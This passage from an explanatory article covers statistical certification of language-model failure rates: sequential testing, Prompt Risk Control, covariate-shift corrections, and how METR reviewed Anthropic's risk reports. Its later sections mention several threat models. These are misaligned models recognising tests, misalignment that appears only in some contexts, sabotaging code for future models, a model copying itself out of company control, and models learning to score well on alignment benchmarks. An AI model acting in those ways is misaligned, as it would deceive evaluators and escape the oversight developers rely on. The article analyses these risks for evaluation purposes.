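Statisticians solve this with a running score that starts at 1. To certify a rate below p₀, the developer picks a smaller rate b that the model might plausibly have and updates the score after every label:

- after an acceptable output, multiply by (1 − b)/(1 − p₀)
- after a failure, multiply by b/p₀

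If the true rate is p₀, the score stays the same on average, and if the rate is higher, it tends to fall. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check after every label, stop at any time, and certify that the rate is below p₀ once the score reaches 20.

The table compares how many labels are needed to certify 0.1%, using b = 0.02% for the running score. The middle column is valid only if the developer fixed the sample size in advance.

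| Failures found | Labels needed with a fixed sample | Labels needed with the running score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,740 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 5,750 |
| 2 | 6,290 | 7,770 |

Being able to look at the results at any time requires about a quarter more labels in these cases. Setting b to zero would eliminate the extra labels for a run with no failures, but a single failure would then permanently reduce the score to zero.

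When usage drifts, a score of 20 is evidence only that the failure rate hasn't been at or above 0.1% the whole time. The rate could still be that high today, because a long clean period can hide a recent rise. The developer therefore has to start new scores regularly, and even then a small change may go unnoticed for a long time, as it did with the monitor in *Available Guardrails*.

### Forecasting or declining to certify

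Some developers have none of these options. They can't label outputs before release, customers expect the model to handle every kind of request, and no one believes any particular cap. The only risk bound they could honestly certify is 100%, so they may as well decline to give one. Declining can be the right answer, as it was when Liu and colleagues' method returned no certificate for two models on news questions.

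A forecast is more useful to someone who has to decide anyway. It should state the failure rate, the kind of failure, the grader, the period it covers, and the errors of earlier forecasts. Other people can then score it, which gives the developer a reason to be careful. But a customer who needs a firm limit still has to decide how much to trust the forecaster.

A developer can still release a model it has declined to certify. The decision then rests on judgement, and people may gradually come to treat a best guess as a guarantee if nobody has written down the difference.

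### Prompt Risk Control

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2024) was an early attempt to give companies a usable guarantee for language models. A company that builds a chatbot usually adds its own set of instructions to every request. The method uses validation data to compute an upper bound on the risk of each candidate set, and keeps the sets whose bound is below a threshold. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the true risk of every set it keeps is below the threshold.

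One experiment used 20 candidate sets of instructions and 3,500 user queries, and required at least 92.5% of responses to have a toxicity score below 0.05. The instructions that produced the most helpful answers broke this limit on new data from the same source. The most helpful instructions on the certified list met it. The limit leaves the worst 7.5% of responses unrestricted, so it offers no protection against rare failures.

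The basic guarantee requires validation data from the deployment distribution, and the company must know if its supplier changes the model. For covariate shift, Zollo and colleagues add a correction that uses unlabelled deployment inputs:

1. Train a classifier to tell validation inputs from deployment inputs, and use it to calculate a confidence interval for each density ratio.
2. Keep each validation example with a probability proportional to its estimated ratio. If the largest ratio is b, about one example in b remains.
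3. Compute the bound from the remaining examples.
4. Loosen it to allow for errors in the ratios.

The test used 40,000 scored queries from ordinary use and about 39,000 unscored ones that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The uncorrected bound on the median toxicity score was 0.00078, which was wrong because the true median was higher, at 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 was valid but about 19 times the true median.

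The experiment had a large sample of the hostile queries it was meant to guard against. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution people could easily anticipate would not be truly adversarial. A later proof by Liu and colleagues implies that, for text, useful confidence intervals for the ratios also require an assumption about how the ratios vary between inputs.

Other successors measure different risks. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) set a lower limit on how many responses a model will give to a prompt before one is unsafe. Failures may be too rare to appear within any practical number of samples, so they treat the problem like a medical study in which many patients are still alive at the end, and spread the samples over prompts to get the most information. They call the guarantee "distribution-free"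 because the method works for any distribution of prompts, but this doesn't mean it tolerates a shift from one distribution to another.

### What developers' risk reports claim

Developers' reports arguing that their most capable models are safe enough to use rarely use methods like these. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the risk of models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe is "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems and reviewed the pilot, notes that Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. Such a scope works like a shift cap expressed in words, and the conclusion is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that models within the scope behave alike.

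Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The claims express probability in words. For example, severe misalignment that is present everywhere and unnoticed is "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Several parts of Anthropic's argument concern the difference between testing and use. Anthropic separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which tests are most likely to miss. It also judges that customers' use is less likely to lead to catastrophic harm than use by its own staff. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly with scale. Anthropic presents these as ways its conclusion could be wrong but, unlike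 with a failure point, doesn't specify how large either effect would have to be to make it wrong.

Anthropic also describes measures that restrict deployment, including monitoring of its staff's use, isolated environments and classifiers that block certain actions. These limit the damage a model can do more than they limit the shift. That suits the harms Anthropic considers in an earlier risk report, such as hidden flaws in code that would help future misaligned models, or a model copying itself out of the company's control. Such harms need to happen only once, so counting failures in a random sample of outputs would be a poor way to bound them.

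### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers have tended to accept Anthropic's conclusions but find its evidence insufficient to establish them. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

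Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing.

Limited capability is a strong argument where it applies, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophe won't do so under any distribution of inputs. The argument doesn't require a limit on the shift, but it stops applying as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much more access to internal data, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

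An earlier review shows more clearly how a conclusion can be right without adequate evidence. METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

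METR agreed with it because, after the release, its own tests indicated that the model could not do the work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. The lack of reports is weak evidence from deployment, like a clean set of labels from a judge who catches an unknown share of failures.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks that talk of verifying companies' safety claims is premature. She argues that the claims are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that the models learned during training to do well on them. She also doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve their successors could suddenly change that risk.

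Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and competitors can copy what works. For a claim about failure rates, that evidence would include how the evaluators chose the prompts, how often the judge is wrong and how many real outputs anyone has labelled. Trade secrets and limited staff restrict how much they can publish. METR's own report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and the code.
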